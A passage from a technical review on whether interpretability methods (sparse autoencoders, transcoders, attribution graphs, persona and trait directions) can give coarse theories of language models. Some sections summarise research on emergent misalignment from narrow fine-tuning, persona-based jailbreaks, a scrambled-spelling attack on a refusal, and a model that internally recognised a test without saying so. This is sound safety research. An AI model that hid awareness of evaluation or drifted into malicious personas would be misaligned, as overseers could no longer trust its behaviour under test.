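These theories partly support the analogy with physics. They predict a macroscopic law without tracking individual weights, and the 1/m law holds for many different feature frequencies. But they do this by treating features as interchangeable. If a feature for French text and a feature for requests to build weapons were equally common, swapping them would leave the predicted loss unchanged, so two models with the same loss could behave very differently.

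As in Weaver's disorganized complexity, a scaling law predicts only a model's overall error, not what the model does. Features were supposed to avoid this kind of averaging, which also hides rare skills. In the quantization model, learning a skill that matters for one token in a billion lowers the loss by a billionth of b − a, whether the skill is recalling a village's postcode or helping to make a nerve agent.

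The quantization model keeps some differences between skills, because it ranks them by frequency. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting when a model will acquire a skill by estimating how often that skill would help predict the training text. By their formulas with α = 0.1, a skill that is half as common takes twice as much data to learn, or about 1.9 times as many parameters. Such a forecast would be useful for safety, but it requires identifying the skill, measuring its frequency, and knowing that it doesn't depend on other skills.

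Treating features as interchangeable can cause errors even in the predicted loss. When Guo and colleagues made some features more common than others, their theory for wide networks predicted no change in loss, but the measured loss fell. In the trained networks, common features had more space and therefore less interference. To explain this, the theorists had to let the space vary by feature.

The average overlap between features can be especially misleading about individual behaviors. Among 50,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, there are 1.25 billion pairs. A typical overlap is 0.03, but the largest is likely to be about 0.19. That one pair has almost no effect on the mean, yet it could matter a great deal if it linked an ordinary topic to a dangerous behavior. Finding it would require identifying the two features and measuring their directions.

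## Sparse features as a replacement for a language model's layers

Researchers mostly use two related kinds of auxiliary network, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders, to find features in a language model and measure their directions. A transcoder can also replace part of the model, so researchers can run a version of the model built from features and check whether it behaves like the original.

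### Learning a dictionary

An SAE holds a large dictionary of directions. Given an activation x, it computes a score for every direction and sets the low scores to zero. The scores that remain are the strengths of the active features. Multiplying each active direction by its strength and adding the results gives an approximation x̂. A typical training objective is to minimize

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ tanh(c aᵢ),

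where aᵢ is the strength of feature i, and λ and c are constants. The first term penalizes inaccuracy. Because tanh levels off at one, each strongly active feature adds about λ, so the second term roughly counts the active features. A design called TopK has no such penalty and simply keeps the k highest positive scores.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers and the dictionary contains three directions, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). For the activation (3, 4), the scores are 3, 4 and 5. An SAE that keeps only the highest score returns 5C, which is exactly (3, 4). For (3.2, 3.6), C again has the highest score, 4.8, but 4.8C = (2.88, 3.84) leaves a squared error of 0.16. Using A and B together would remove the error but require a second active feature, so C alone gives a lower loss whenever λ is above 0.16. The features that the SAE finds therefore depend partly on λ, which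 the researcher chooses.

A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, so each feature reads along one direction and writes along another. If a layer turns (3, 4) into (10, −5), feature C could read a strength of 5 from the input and write 5 × (2, −1). Each transformer layer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a block of neurons called an MLP. Transcoders usually replace the MLPs.

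In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest dictionary for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features, with about 88 active on a typical token and a reconstruction error of 11.5 percent. The largest one for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token and an error of 21.7 percent.

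Eighty-eight numbers are a short description of a token, but the description must also specify which 88 features are active. We calculate that this takes about 1,600 bits with a dictionary of 10 million features. Although the list of features for any one token is short, the list for the whole model includes all 10 million.

### Running the model on features

Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP's output with the transcoder's and left the attention heads unchanged. They then compared this replacement model's most likely next token with the original model's on varied text. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, which excluded the easy ones. With the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, the two models' predictions matched 50 percent of the time.

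A model's vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens, so 50 percent agreement is far above chance, and the features must account for much of the computation. But a replacement that disagrees with the model half the time isn't yet an adequate theory of it. Part of the disagreement comes from errors that build up across layers. A small error in one layer slightly changes the input to the next, whose transcoder was trained only on inputs from the original model.

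### Error nodes

For a closer match, Ameisen and colleagues build a separate "local" replacement model for each prompt. They first run the original model on the prompt and record, for every token and layer, the difference e between the true MLP output y and the transcoder's output ŷ. Then they add that difference back in:

y = ŷ + e.

They also freeze the attention weights and the model's activation-rescaling factors at their values on that prompt. The local model then reproduces every activation and output score exactly.

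The exact match is guaranteed whatever the features are. Even if a transcoder always returned zero, the error e would equal y and the match would still be exact. Ameisen and colleagues do not claim that the match shows that the local model and the original model use the same mechanism. They compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

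The local model is useful because it is simple enough to draw as an attribution graph, with a node for each active feature, each token of the prompt, each error term and each likely output. The edge from one feature to another equals the first feature's strength times a fixed weight, so a feature of strength 2 with a weight of 0.5 contributes 1. A feature's incoming contributions add up to its score before the threshold. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them.

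For example, Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The graph contains a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features that promote the word's first letter, to features that promote "DAG". They had to prune the graph heavily to make it readable, because full graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts. Cutting the number of nodes tenfold typically reduces the behavior explained by 20 percent.

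The error nodes show how much the features miss. In one representative graph, 61 percent of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt through features, and the other 39 percent started at error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37 percent traced back to the prompt. The features can miss much more when a prompt is unusual. When a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. This is a serious gap for safety researchers, because attackers deliberately write unusual prompts.

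Frozen attention hides other steps. The model predicts "Sally" after "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph shows that this prediction came from the earlier "Sally," but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt." Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, replaced attention as well as MLPs with sparse features in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. In one position, the program gave a checkmating queen move a probability of 28.8 percent and a pawn capture 35.8 percent. They traced this preference to features that put too much weight on defending a pawn.

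### Testing the graph by intervention

A better test of the local model is to change a feature and check whether the original model responds in the same way. Causal abstraction requires this kind of test. Ameisen and colleagues found that, one layer after a change, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but predicted the size of these later responses less accurately.

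Cross-layer features can also hide part of the mechanism. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with one transcoder per layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed this chain into features in the first layer. That made the graph easier to read, but it also removed a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other, and the original model may contain that loop.

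An attribution graph describes only one prompt, but a theory should cover many. The weights between transcoder features are the same for every prompt, so in principle they could supply general laws. Ameisen and colleagues found some in arithmetic, where features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 feed features that promote answers ending in 5, as do features for numbers ending in 7 and 8. Outside such narrow areas, they found most of these weights hard to interpret, partly because features that are never active together can still have large weights between them.

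### Good reconstruction and good replacement

SAEs and transcoders are trained to reconstruct activations accurately, but the parts of an activation that vary most need not be the parts the model uses. Suppose a layer's output has one component with a variance of 9 that has no effect on later layers, and another with a variance of 1 that determines whether the model writes "is" or "are." An approximation that keeps only the first component leaves just 10 percent of the variance unexplained, but it loses the information that determines the verb. The model would still write the right verb if the approximation kept only the second component, even though 90 percent of the variance would be unexplained.

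Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a similar divergence in real models. As an alternative to transcoders, they kept only the most active neurons in an MLP, around 50 per token, and passed the result through a trained linear map. On Google's open model Gemma 3 4B, transcoders left much less variance unexplained, but the neuron-based version more closely matched the original model's next-token probabilities. The same pattern appeared in other models.

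The neurons had an advantage, because the linear map was trained partly to match those probabilities and standard transcoders aren't. The Gemma Scope transcoders did better than neurons on a different measure, the share of influence in an attribution graph that passes through features, although TopK transcoders had no such lead. So the best units depend on the observable, as in Greenspan and colleagues' scheme.

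Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons, with nearly the same reading and writing directions. In 13 open transcoders, these copies typically accounted for about half of all feature activity in late layers. The other features varied more between training runs, stayed closer to their random starting values, and matched the MLP's response to small changes less closely.

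A feature that copies one neuron is hardly a collective variable, since it depends on only one part of the layer. But the remaining features respond to patterns that single neurons don't. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases. For 75.6 percent of the phrases, the best transcoder feature was active on the phrase in the text that activated it most strongly. For neurons, the figure was close to zero.

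### Different dictionaries give different units

The toy dictionary shows why larger dictionaries tend to contain narrower features. With only A and B, the activation (3, 4) needs two active features. If this activation occurs often, the dictionary can give it a direction of its own, so that it needs only one. A larger dictionary can do this for more special cases, and researchers call the result feature splitting.

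Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the dictionary grew. In chess, where researchers can check a feature's meaning against precise rules, Lin and colleagues found a feature for the starting square of the program's preferred move. The feature was right 88 percent of the time it was active, but it was active on only 1.7 percent of these starting squares.

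Splitting could fit a coarse theory if every feature in a small dictionary were the sum of several features in a larger one, because moving from the large dictionary to the small one would then resemble a renormalization step. But a specific feature sometimes activates in place of a general one, so that the general feature covers, for example, only American cities other than New York and Los Angeles. A law about American cities based on that feature would fail for the two most prominent cases. To get units at a useful level, Ameisen and colleagues group related features by hand, which they say is laborious and probably loses information.

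Dictionaries of the same size also differ when training starts from a different random seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted the features that had a close match in a dictionary trained from another seed:

| Dictionary size | Features with a match | Share of dictionary | Share of feature activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 31% | 29.6% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 21.6% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 13.7% |

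Making the dictionary about thirty times larger only doubled the number of features that appeared in both runs. In the smallest dictionary, 7,600 of the 9,800 matched features were copies of neurons, so most of these matches were already visible without a transcoder.

Two dictionaries with different features could still contain the same information. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Karl Li (2026) tested this by writing each feature direction from one seed as a combination of a few directions from another. Only 20 percent of the directions needed just one counterpart. Pairing features one to one reproduced 22 percent of the attribution graph between two layers, measured by squared size, while allowing combinations reproduced 57 percent. A law about features might therefore carry over between seeds if researchers first rewrote its variables in terms of the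 other seed's features, but this conversion is far from exact.

Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose feature directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained SAEs on several standard evaluations. High scores on those evaluations are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the network's own units.

### Does one layer's feature list determine the next?

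A dictionary's features, whatever units they are, could still form a theory if the features in one layer determined those in the next. This was nearly true in the modular-addition network. Li's main experiment tested it in three small Pythia language models, using public pairs of TopK SAEs trained on neighboring layers. Most of these SAEs keep 16 of 32,768 features at each position in the text.

At each of 512 positions, Li set one active feature in the earlier layer to zero and recorded which features the next layer's SAE selected. The selection changed in 74 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the pair of layers. Even lowering the feature's strength by a tenth changed the selection in about a fifth to a quarter of cases.

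The reason is that many features have scores close to the cutoff. For example, suppose a TopK SAE keeps two features, and three features have scores of 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0. An intervention lowers the second score to 3.0 and raises the third to 3.2. Both scores barely change, but the second feature's strength drops from 3.1 to zero and the third's rises from zero to 3.2. In Li's data, the features that entered or left the selection accounted for an average of 73 to 84 percent of the squared size of the total change in strengths.

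A standard attribution graph misses these jumps because it keeps the original selection. In the example, it predicts a small decrease in the second feature and no change in the third. Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to the score of every feature, active or not, and then selects again. Li measured each graph's error relative to the size of the true change, so that 0 is perfect and predicting no change scores 1. In the invented example, the standard graph's error is 0.98. The median errors in real models were:

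| SAE pair | Standard graph | Margin graph |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7 | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-70M on deduplicated text, TopK | 0.794 | 0.128 |
| Pythia-70M on deduplicated text, ReLU | 0.075 | 0.022 |

The last pair of SAEs uses ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and has no other cutoff. Their features grow smoothly from zero, so both graphs do well. The jumps in the other rows therefore come largely from the TopK rule rather than the language model. However, the ReLU SAEs left more of the variance unexplained, 17 and 22 percent compared with 13 and 16 percent for the TopK pair on the same model and layers. Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders also have a threshold at which a feature's strength jumps, although they don't fix the number of active features. Ameisen and colleagues had suggested looking for inactive features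 that are "one ablation away" from being active, and Li's results suggest that such features are common in TopK SAEs.

The success of the margin graph shows that the list of active features leaves out how far each inactive feature is below the cutoff. Two activations can have the same active features at the same strengths while an inactive feature is just below the cutoff in one and far below it in the other. The same intervention can then select different features in the two cases. The same kind of counterexample ruled out closure for the network with two weights, where two networks with the same output learned at different speeds.

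Keeping the score of every inactive feature would restore the missing information but undo the coarse-graining. An activation in Pythia-70M has 512 numbers, and the 32,768 scores would be 64 times as many. Both graphs also take their weights from derivatives of the original network at the given activation. A theory in feature variables would have to provide those weights without the original network.

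The margin graph doesn't currently save time either. For 48 interventions at one position, it took 10.3 milliseconds on a data-center GPU, while rerunning the relevant part of the model took 2.93 milliseconds. Its accuracy also depends on interventions being small enough that the network responds almost linearly. When Li removed all 16 active features at once in the main Pythia-70M pair, the margin graph's error was 0.670, slightly worse than the standard graph's 0.631.

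### Better feature predictions, worse output predictions

Li then tested whether predicting the features more accurately helps to predict what the model writes, using a task where the model must choose the verb form that agrees with the subject. For 4,893 interventions on the main Pythia-70M pair, Li inserted each graph's predicted feature strengths into layer 4, kept the SAE's original reconstruction error, and ran the rest of the model. Li measured the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms. The average error in predicting the change in this gap was 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.285 for the margin graph, compared with 0.237 for predicting no change.

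The reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the features miss, explains this. In the earlier example, one feature drops from 3.1 to zero and another jumps from zero to 3.2. If their directions are perpendicular, the SAE's reconstruction moves by about 4.5, even if the real activation moved by only a few tenths. The reconstruction and the error must add up to the activation, so the error has to move almost as far the other way. In the public TopK pairs, the change in the reconstruction due to features switching on or off was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the change in the activation. Li's test inserted that change in the reconstruction without the matching change in the error.

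The standard graph predicts neither the jump nor the compensating change, and these two omissions largely cancel. The margin graph predicts the jump but not the compensating change, so it moves the model further from its true state even though it predicts the features better.

For a theory in feature variables, this is a bigger problem than an inaccurate graph. Greenspan and colleagues want an observable to depend on the features an analyst keeps and hardly at all on the discarded part. The margin graph's feature strengths were nearly right, but the discarded part was out of date. The outdated part was enough to cause an average error of 0.285 in the verb gap, larger than the average effect the graph was supposed to predict. The discarded part changes along with the features, so it isn't a fixed background or independent noise, and a theory that omits it needs another way to account for its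 effects.

Li also tried to predict across two layers. When Li converted the predicted feature changes at the middle layer back into an activation and continued from there, the final error was 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph, which is no better than predicting no change. Using activations throughout and converting to features only at the end gave an error of 0.053. The full activation therefore predicts the later features well, but the middle-layer features lose nearly all of the relevant information.

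Those results come from three small models, and the verb test covers only one task and one pair of SAEs. Both SAEs in a pair were trained to describe activations, whereas a transcoder is trained to reproduce a layer's computation. A smoother dictionary trained to predict the next layer's features might do much better. Still, the growing discrepancies that Ameisen and colleagues found with transcoders are a similar problem in larger models.

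### Whether to keep looking for a complete account

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change in priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team had mainly tried to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Complete accounts have proved hard to obtain, and the team now puts more weight on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

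Much of the reason is urgency. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so it is riskier to rely on reading what they write. Anthropic also needs to investigate actual misbehavior, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to directly solving safety problems.

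One tool that suits the new priorities translates activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented a situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

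These descriptions are coarse variables too, and training again rewards reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that they are faithful. But the tool can be useful without closure, because an investigator who wants to know what a model represented when it acted doesn't need one layer's description to determine the next layer's. Lindsey says, though, that such methods aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defense.

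Other researchers think complete accounts seemed out of reach because the field chose the wrong units. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread early evidence as superposition and that a network's own neurons are its natural building blocks. Cammarata treats the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and estimates that about 90 percent of these sides in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main job, often with related jobs that developed from it. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself." Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

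A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. According to a summary of the evidence in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in one type of model raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. Testingthewaters finds the work convincing but notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to those companies' unpublished designs.

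Using neurons as the units would avoid two difficulties with sparse dictionaries. A trained network has only one set of neurons, so the units don't depend on the seed of a second network, and the full set reproduces the MLP without an error term. But the full set is the microstate, so a coarse theory would have to drop activations below some cutoff. Neurons just below the cutoff could then cause the same problem as Li's inactive features, unless their combined effect on the next layer is small enough to ignore or regular enough to predict. Repeating Li's experiment with neurons would show whether it is.

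## Single directions that track a trait in a language model

A sparse dictionary can contain millions of features, but a researcher may want to track only one trait, such as how malicious or flattering a model is being. A single direction in activation space can measure it with one number per response, which makes the direction the closest thing language models have to an order parameter like magnetization.

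### From two averages to one number

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, computed such a direction for altruism in a small open model, Qwen 2.5-7B. They gave the model 50 moral dilemmas, with instructions to respond either altruistically or selfishly. A second model rated the responses, and Sun and Zhang kept only the pairs that showed the intended contrast. They averaged the activations in one layer over each response and took the difference between the two groups:

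v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it).

We score a new response by projecting its activation a onto v, that is, by taking the dot product a·v and dividing it by the length of v.

As an invented example, suppose each activation has only two numbers. Two altruistic responses have activations (4, 6) and (6, 4), and two selfish ones have (1, 2) and (3, 0). The means are (5, 5) and (2, 1), so v = (3, 4), which has length 5. The altruistic responses score 7.2 and 6.8, and the selfish ones 2.2 and 1.8. New responses at (5, 1) and (1, 4) both score 3.8, closer to the selfish scores, although their activations are quite different.

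Researchers can also steer the model by adding a multiple of v to its activations while it generates text. Adding 2v to (5, 1) gives (6.2, 2.6) and raises the score to 5.8.

Zero has no special meaning on this scale, whereas an order parameter is zero in the disordered phase. The trait also may not lie along one line. When Sun and Zhang steered the model toward altruism in a game where it could share $100 with another player, its average gift rose from $15 to as much as $55. Strong steering away from altruism also increased the gift, though it should have reduced it. Steering along a direction for forgiveness made the model sound more forgiving in every game, but its choices became less forgiving in several of them.

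### Trait directions during pretraining

A useful coarse variable should keep its meaning while the details beneath it change. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They used OLMo-3 7B, an open model whose developers published checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from throughout pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text. They computed directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor at 17 of these checkpoints. A model can't reliably follow instructions during pretraining, so they had it continue text about a character named Alex, who might, for instance, intend to cause harm.

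Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherently. The steering effect for evil leveled off after about 12 billion tokens, while steering for humor barely worked even by the end of pretraining. Directions from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model, although later ones generally had more effect.

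The early and final directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.3, or an angle of about 73 degrees. They overlap far more than two random directions would, but only about 9 percent of the early direction's squared length lies along the final one.

Successful steering also doesn't show that the early direction would give the right reading. In the two-number example, suppose later layers use only the first number. Adding (3, 4) and adding (3, −4) have exactly the same effect on the output, but the altruistic response at (4, 6) scores 7.2 along the first direction and −2.4 along the second. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) prove in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that, to a first approximation, many directions steer equivalently whenever later layers ignore part of the activation. They also computed directions for five traits by two methods and found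 similar effects on the output, even for a pair with a cosine similarity of −0.54. A simpler explanation for that pair would be that neither direction had much effect.

The content of a trait also shifts. In the text that Moskvoretskii and colleagues used to compute the evil direction, sadism became more common early in pretraining. In the sycophantic text, failure to directly address a problematic view became less common. This decline didn't recur in a second model, Apertus-8B, and early evil directions in that model had almost no effect on the finished chat model.

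They also elicited evil in three ways: by describing a character, by writing dialogue, and by narrating events. The average increases in evil, on a scale from 0 to 100, were:

| Source of the direction | Steering descriptions | Steering dialogue | Steering narration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogue | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Narration | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |

All three directions worked, and the effect depended more on the text being steered than on the text that supplied the direction. Steering at the same strength had three to five times as much effect in dialogue as in narration, so a law relating steering strength to evil would need a different constant for each kind of text.

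### A phase transition in fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that the model also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Later that year, Edward Turner and colleagues produced the effect in "model organisms," small, simple setups built to study it. They fine-tuned on narrow datasets such as bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice on extreme sports.

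The simplest organism leaves the original weights frozen and trains only two lists of numbers, A and B. For an input x to the chosen layer, these add

α(A·x)B

to the output, where α is a fixed scale. The addition reads one number from the input and writes along one direction, so the whole difference between the original model and the misaligned one passes through a single number.

Turner and colleagues reported that the trained direction turned sharply over a narrow range of training steps. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) says the transition also appeared in how misbehavior changed as the addition was scaled, and calls phase transitions in this kind of fine-tuning "an established empirical phenomenon." *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts other work, which found that different harmful datasets lead to similar misalignment directions. Together, these results suggest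 an order parameter that has something like universality and that developers could watch during training.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce the transition with Qwen2.5-14B. They trained it on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At regular intervals they asked it eight harmless questions 50 times each, and a judge model scored the answers.

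The first phase produced broad misbehavior. About 40 safe examples then removed most of it, and the model stayed well behaved even when the risky advice returned. But Rao and colleagues noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once they matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again. This result casts more doubt on the model's apparent lasting resistance to risky advice than on the original effect.

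Their other result concerns the transition. To detect a turn, they measured the displacements from the direction's position at each step to its positions five steps earlier and five steps later. The cosine between the two displacements is −1 if the direction is moving in a straight line, 0 if it turns at a right angle and +1 if it doubles back. The cosine spiked near step 200 in the first phase, but not at the same time as the change in misbehavior. In later phases it had many peaks and troughs, whether the model was getting better or worse.

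This challenge is serious but not decisive. Rao and colleagues studied only one model, and they compare the spike from the simplest adapter with misbehavior from a larger one, although they report a similar internal pattern in both. They also note that a coarse measure can make a gradual change look sudden. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it was coherent and its alignment score was below 30. If most scores fall from 35 to 25, the average changes by only 10 points, but the misaligned share can jump from near zero to nearly 100%.

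Other experiments also fit poorly with a single transition. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) tested a model every two steps while training it on bad medical data. Fabricated facts increased from step 2, but malicious answers increased only from around step 14. With bad mathematical data, fabrication rose but malicious answers stayed near zero. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misbehavior usually grew with the logarithm of the improvement in training loss, with some fluctuations. For *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Where misalignment appeared, the models had already learned 93 percent of the coding task on average.

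*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight behaviors separately and found that models with similar overall misalignment rates could differ greatly in which behaviors had shifted. To establish a phase transition in the physical sense, researchers would need to show that some measured quantity changes more sharply in larger models, as Rubin and colleagues did for their two-layer networks.

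### Predicting changes in values from the training data

If trait directions belong in a theory of training, they should help predict how a dataset will change a model before anyone trains on it. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, from the MATS research program, tried to make such predictions for 265 values, such as playfulness and sensitivity to mental health. It ranked a model's values by how often the model favored each one across 43,960 questions that each set two values against each other.

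The researchers computed a direction for each value from example responses. Preference training teaches a model to favor one response over another, so for each pair they subtracted the rejected response's activation from the preferred response's. They averaged these differences over the dataset and projected the average onto each value's direction. The values with the highest projections should then rise most in the ranking.

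Most of the predictions correlated positively with the actual changes, and forecasts made from 1 percent of the data were much the same as those made from all of it. For buggy code, activations gave a useful forecast where a general-purpose text comparison failed. But text comparison did better for ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, and the researchers call their overall results "somewhat inconclusive."

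One reason is that many values rise or fall with the model's general tendency to refuse requests. A method could therefore do well by forecasting only whether refusals will increase. This is partly encouraging for a coarse theory, because it suggests that one or two numbers summarize much of the change in 265 values, but it is less useful to a developer who wants to know about one specific value. The values still tended to move together when the researchers rewrote the evaluation to exclude refusals.

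The effect of a dataset also depends on where the model starts. Suppose a model's own responses average 8 on a safety direction, while a dataset's preferred responses average 5 and its rejected ones 2. The difference of +3 predicts a safer model, but imitating the preferred responses could lower the model's average from 8. The researchers think this is why one dataset meant to teach harmlessness made OLMo-3 less safe. When they reversed the preferences in another dataset, they found it easier to make the model safer than less safe.

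Measuring safety may take more than one number, because a model can apparently become harder to steer toward malice while becoming more willing to help with harmful requests. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that preference training did more than any other stage to make OLMo-3 resist steering toward evil and sycophancy. But in the values study, safety-related values fell at the same stage. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used sparse features to look for unwanted lessons in preference data, and likewise found that training on OLMo-3's preference dataset made a model easier to jailbreak.

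### When a direction counts as a variable

A direction can correlate with a trait and steer it without being part of a theory. The sign-matching heads in the parenthesis networks showed that predicting and causing do not always go together, but even a direction that does both needs a law for what follows from its value.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, came closest to such a law. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements, after showing it N examples of answers from a particular persona, such as a psychopathic one. They also steered it toward the persona with strength m. The log-odds of an answer that fits the persona followed

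am + b + γN^(1−α),

where a, b, γ and α are fitted constants. On steering strengths left out of the fit, predictions and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98.

The formula also predicts how many examples are needed to make the persona's answer more likely than not. With invented constants a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = ½, the log-odds reach zero at N = (4 − m)², which is 16 examples without steering (m = 0) and four with m = 2. The measured crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 with the predicted ones.

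This is a quantitative law with four constants, and it predicts an abrupt change in behavior from a smooth change in evidence. But it describes averages over many yes-or-no questions, and it fails when steering is too strong. In one other model, steering had no clear effect. The variable m measures how strongly the researcher steers the model, whereas a monitor would need a formula that uses the score read from an unsteered response.

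*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's position along a direction that runs from the average of many role-played characters to the model's usual assistant persona. In long conversations, the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance in that position, but only 10 percent of the variance in its change from the previous reply. The position therefore behaves more like the magnetization of a magnet in a changing external field than like a quantity that evolves on its own, so a theory would have to include the user's messages as an input.

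The position also predicts harm only moderately. Its correlation with the rate of harmful replies on the next turn was 0.39 to 0.52, so it explains 15 to 27 percent of the variance. The "angel" and "demon" personas sit at similar distances from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful replies. Still, when Lu and colleagues kept activations from drifting too far from the assistant end of the direction, harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60 percent with no loss on the ability tests.

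A direction's meaning can even reverse within one conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to find a direction that separates true from false answers in Google's Gemma 3. They made sure that it still worked when the prompt told the model to give opposite answers. Then they replayed a conversation in which an AI describes the power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The direction kept working on basic science questions, but on questions related to the conversation it began to score false answers as more factual than true ones. Steering along a fixed direction could also have very different effects at different points in a conversation. The weights never changed, so a law about such a direction would have to specify the conversation as well as the model.

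## Coarse descriptions of networks that use no features

Researchers who use trait directions start with a concept, such as altruism, and then look for a law. Others look for a law connecting quantities that are easy to measure, and leave interpreting those quantities for later. Simon and colleagues take this second approach to training in their learning mechanics, and other groups have tried it on the computation inside a trained model.

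### How learning one example changes another

The neural tangent kernel extends K, from the network with two weights, to many training examples. It is a table with a row and a column for each example. The entry for examples p and i is

Θ_pi = Σ (∂f_p/∂θ_k)(∂f_i/∂θ_k),

where f_p is the network's output on example p and the sum runs over all the weights θ_k. Training on example i changes each weight in proportion to that weight's effect on f_i. Each change then moves f_p in proportion to the same weight's effect on f_p. The entry adds up these products, so it measures how strongly learning example i changes the output on example p. Under gradient flow,

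df_p/dt = −Σ Θ_pi ∂L/∂f_i,

where the sum runs over the training examples.

This equation is exact, but the table itself changes during training, and 50,000 examples give it 2.5 billion entries. Tovey, Krippendorf and colleagues (2024), in *Collective variables of neural networks*, reduce it to two numbers. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries and acts like an effective learning rate. The entropy is

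S = −Σ λ_n log λ_n,

where the λ_n are the table's eigenvalues, scaled to add up to one. It is high if the network can adjust its outputs on different examples independently, and low if they mostly move together.

Suppose there are two examples and both diagonal entries are 1, so the trace is 2. If the off-diagonal entries are 0, learning one example doesn't affect the other, and the entropy is at its maximum of 0.69. If they are 0.8, the entropy is 0.33. If they are 1, the two outputs always change by the same amount and the entropy is zero.

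The same example shows that the two numbers don't form a closed description. Changing 0.8 to −0.8 leaves the trace and entropy unchanged. But if both outputs are too low by 1 and the network minimizes half the squared error, the outputs rise at a rate of 1.8 with 0.8 and 0.2 with −0.8.

### What entropy and trace predicted

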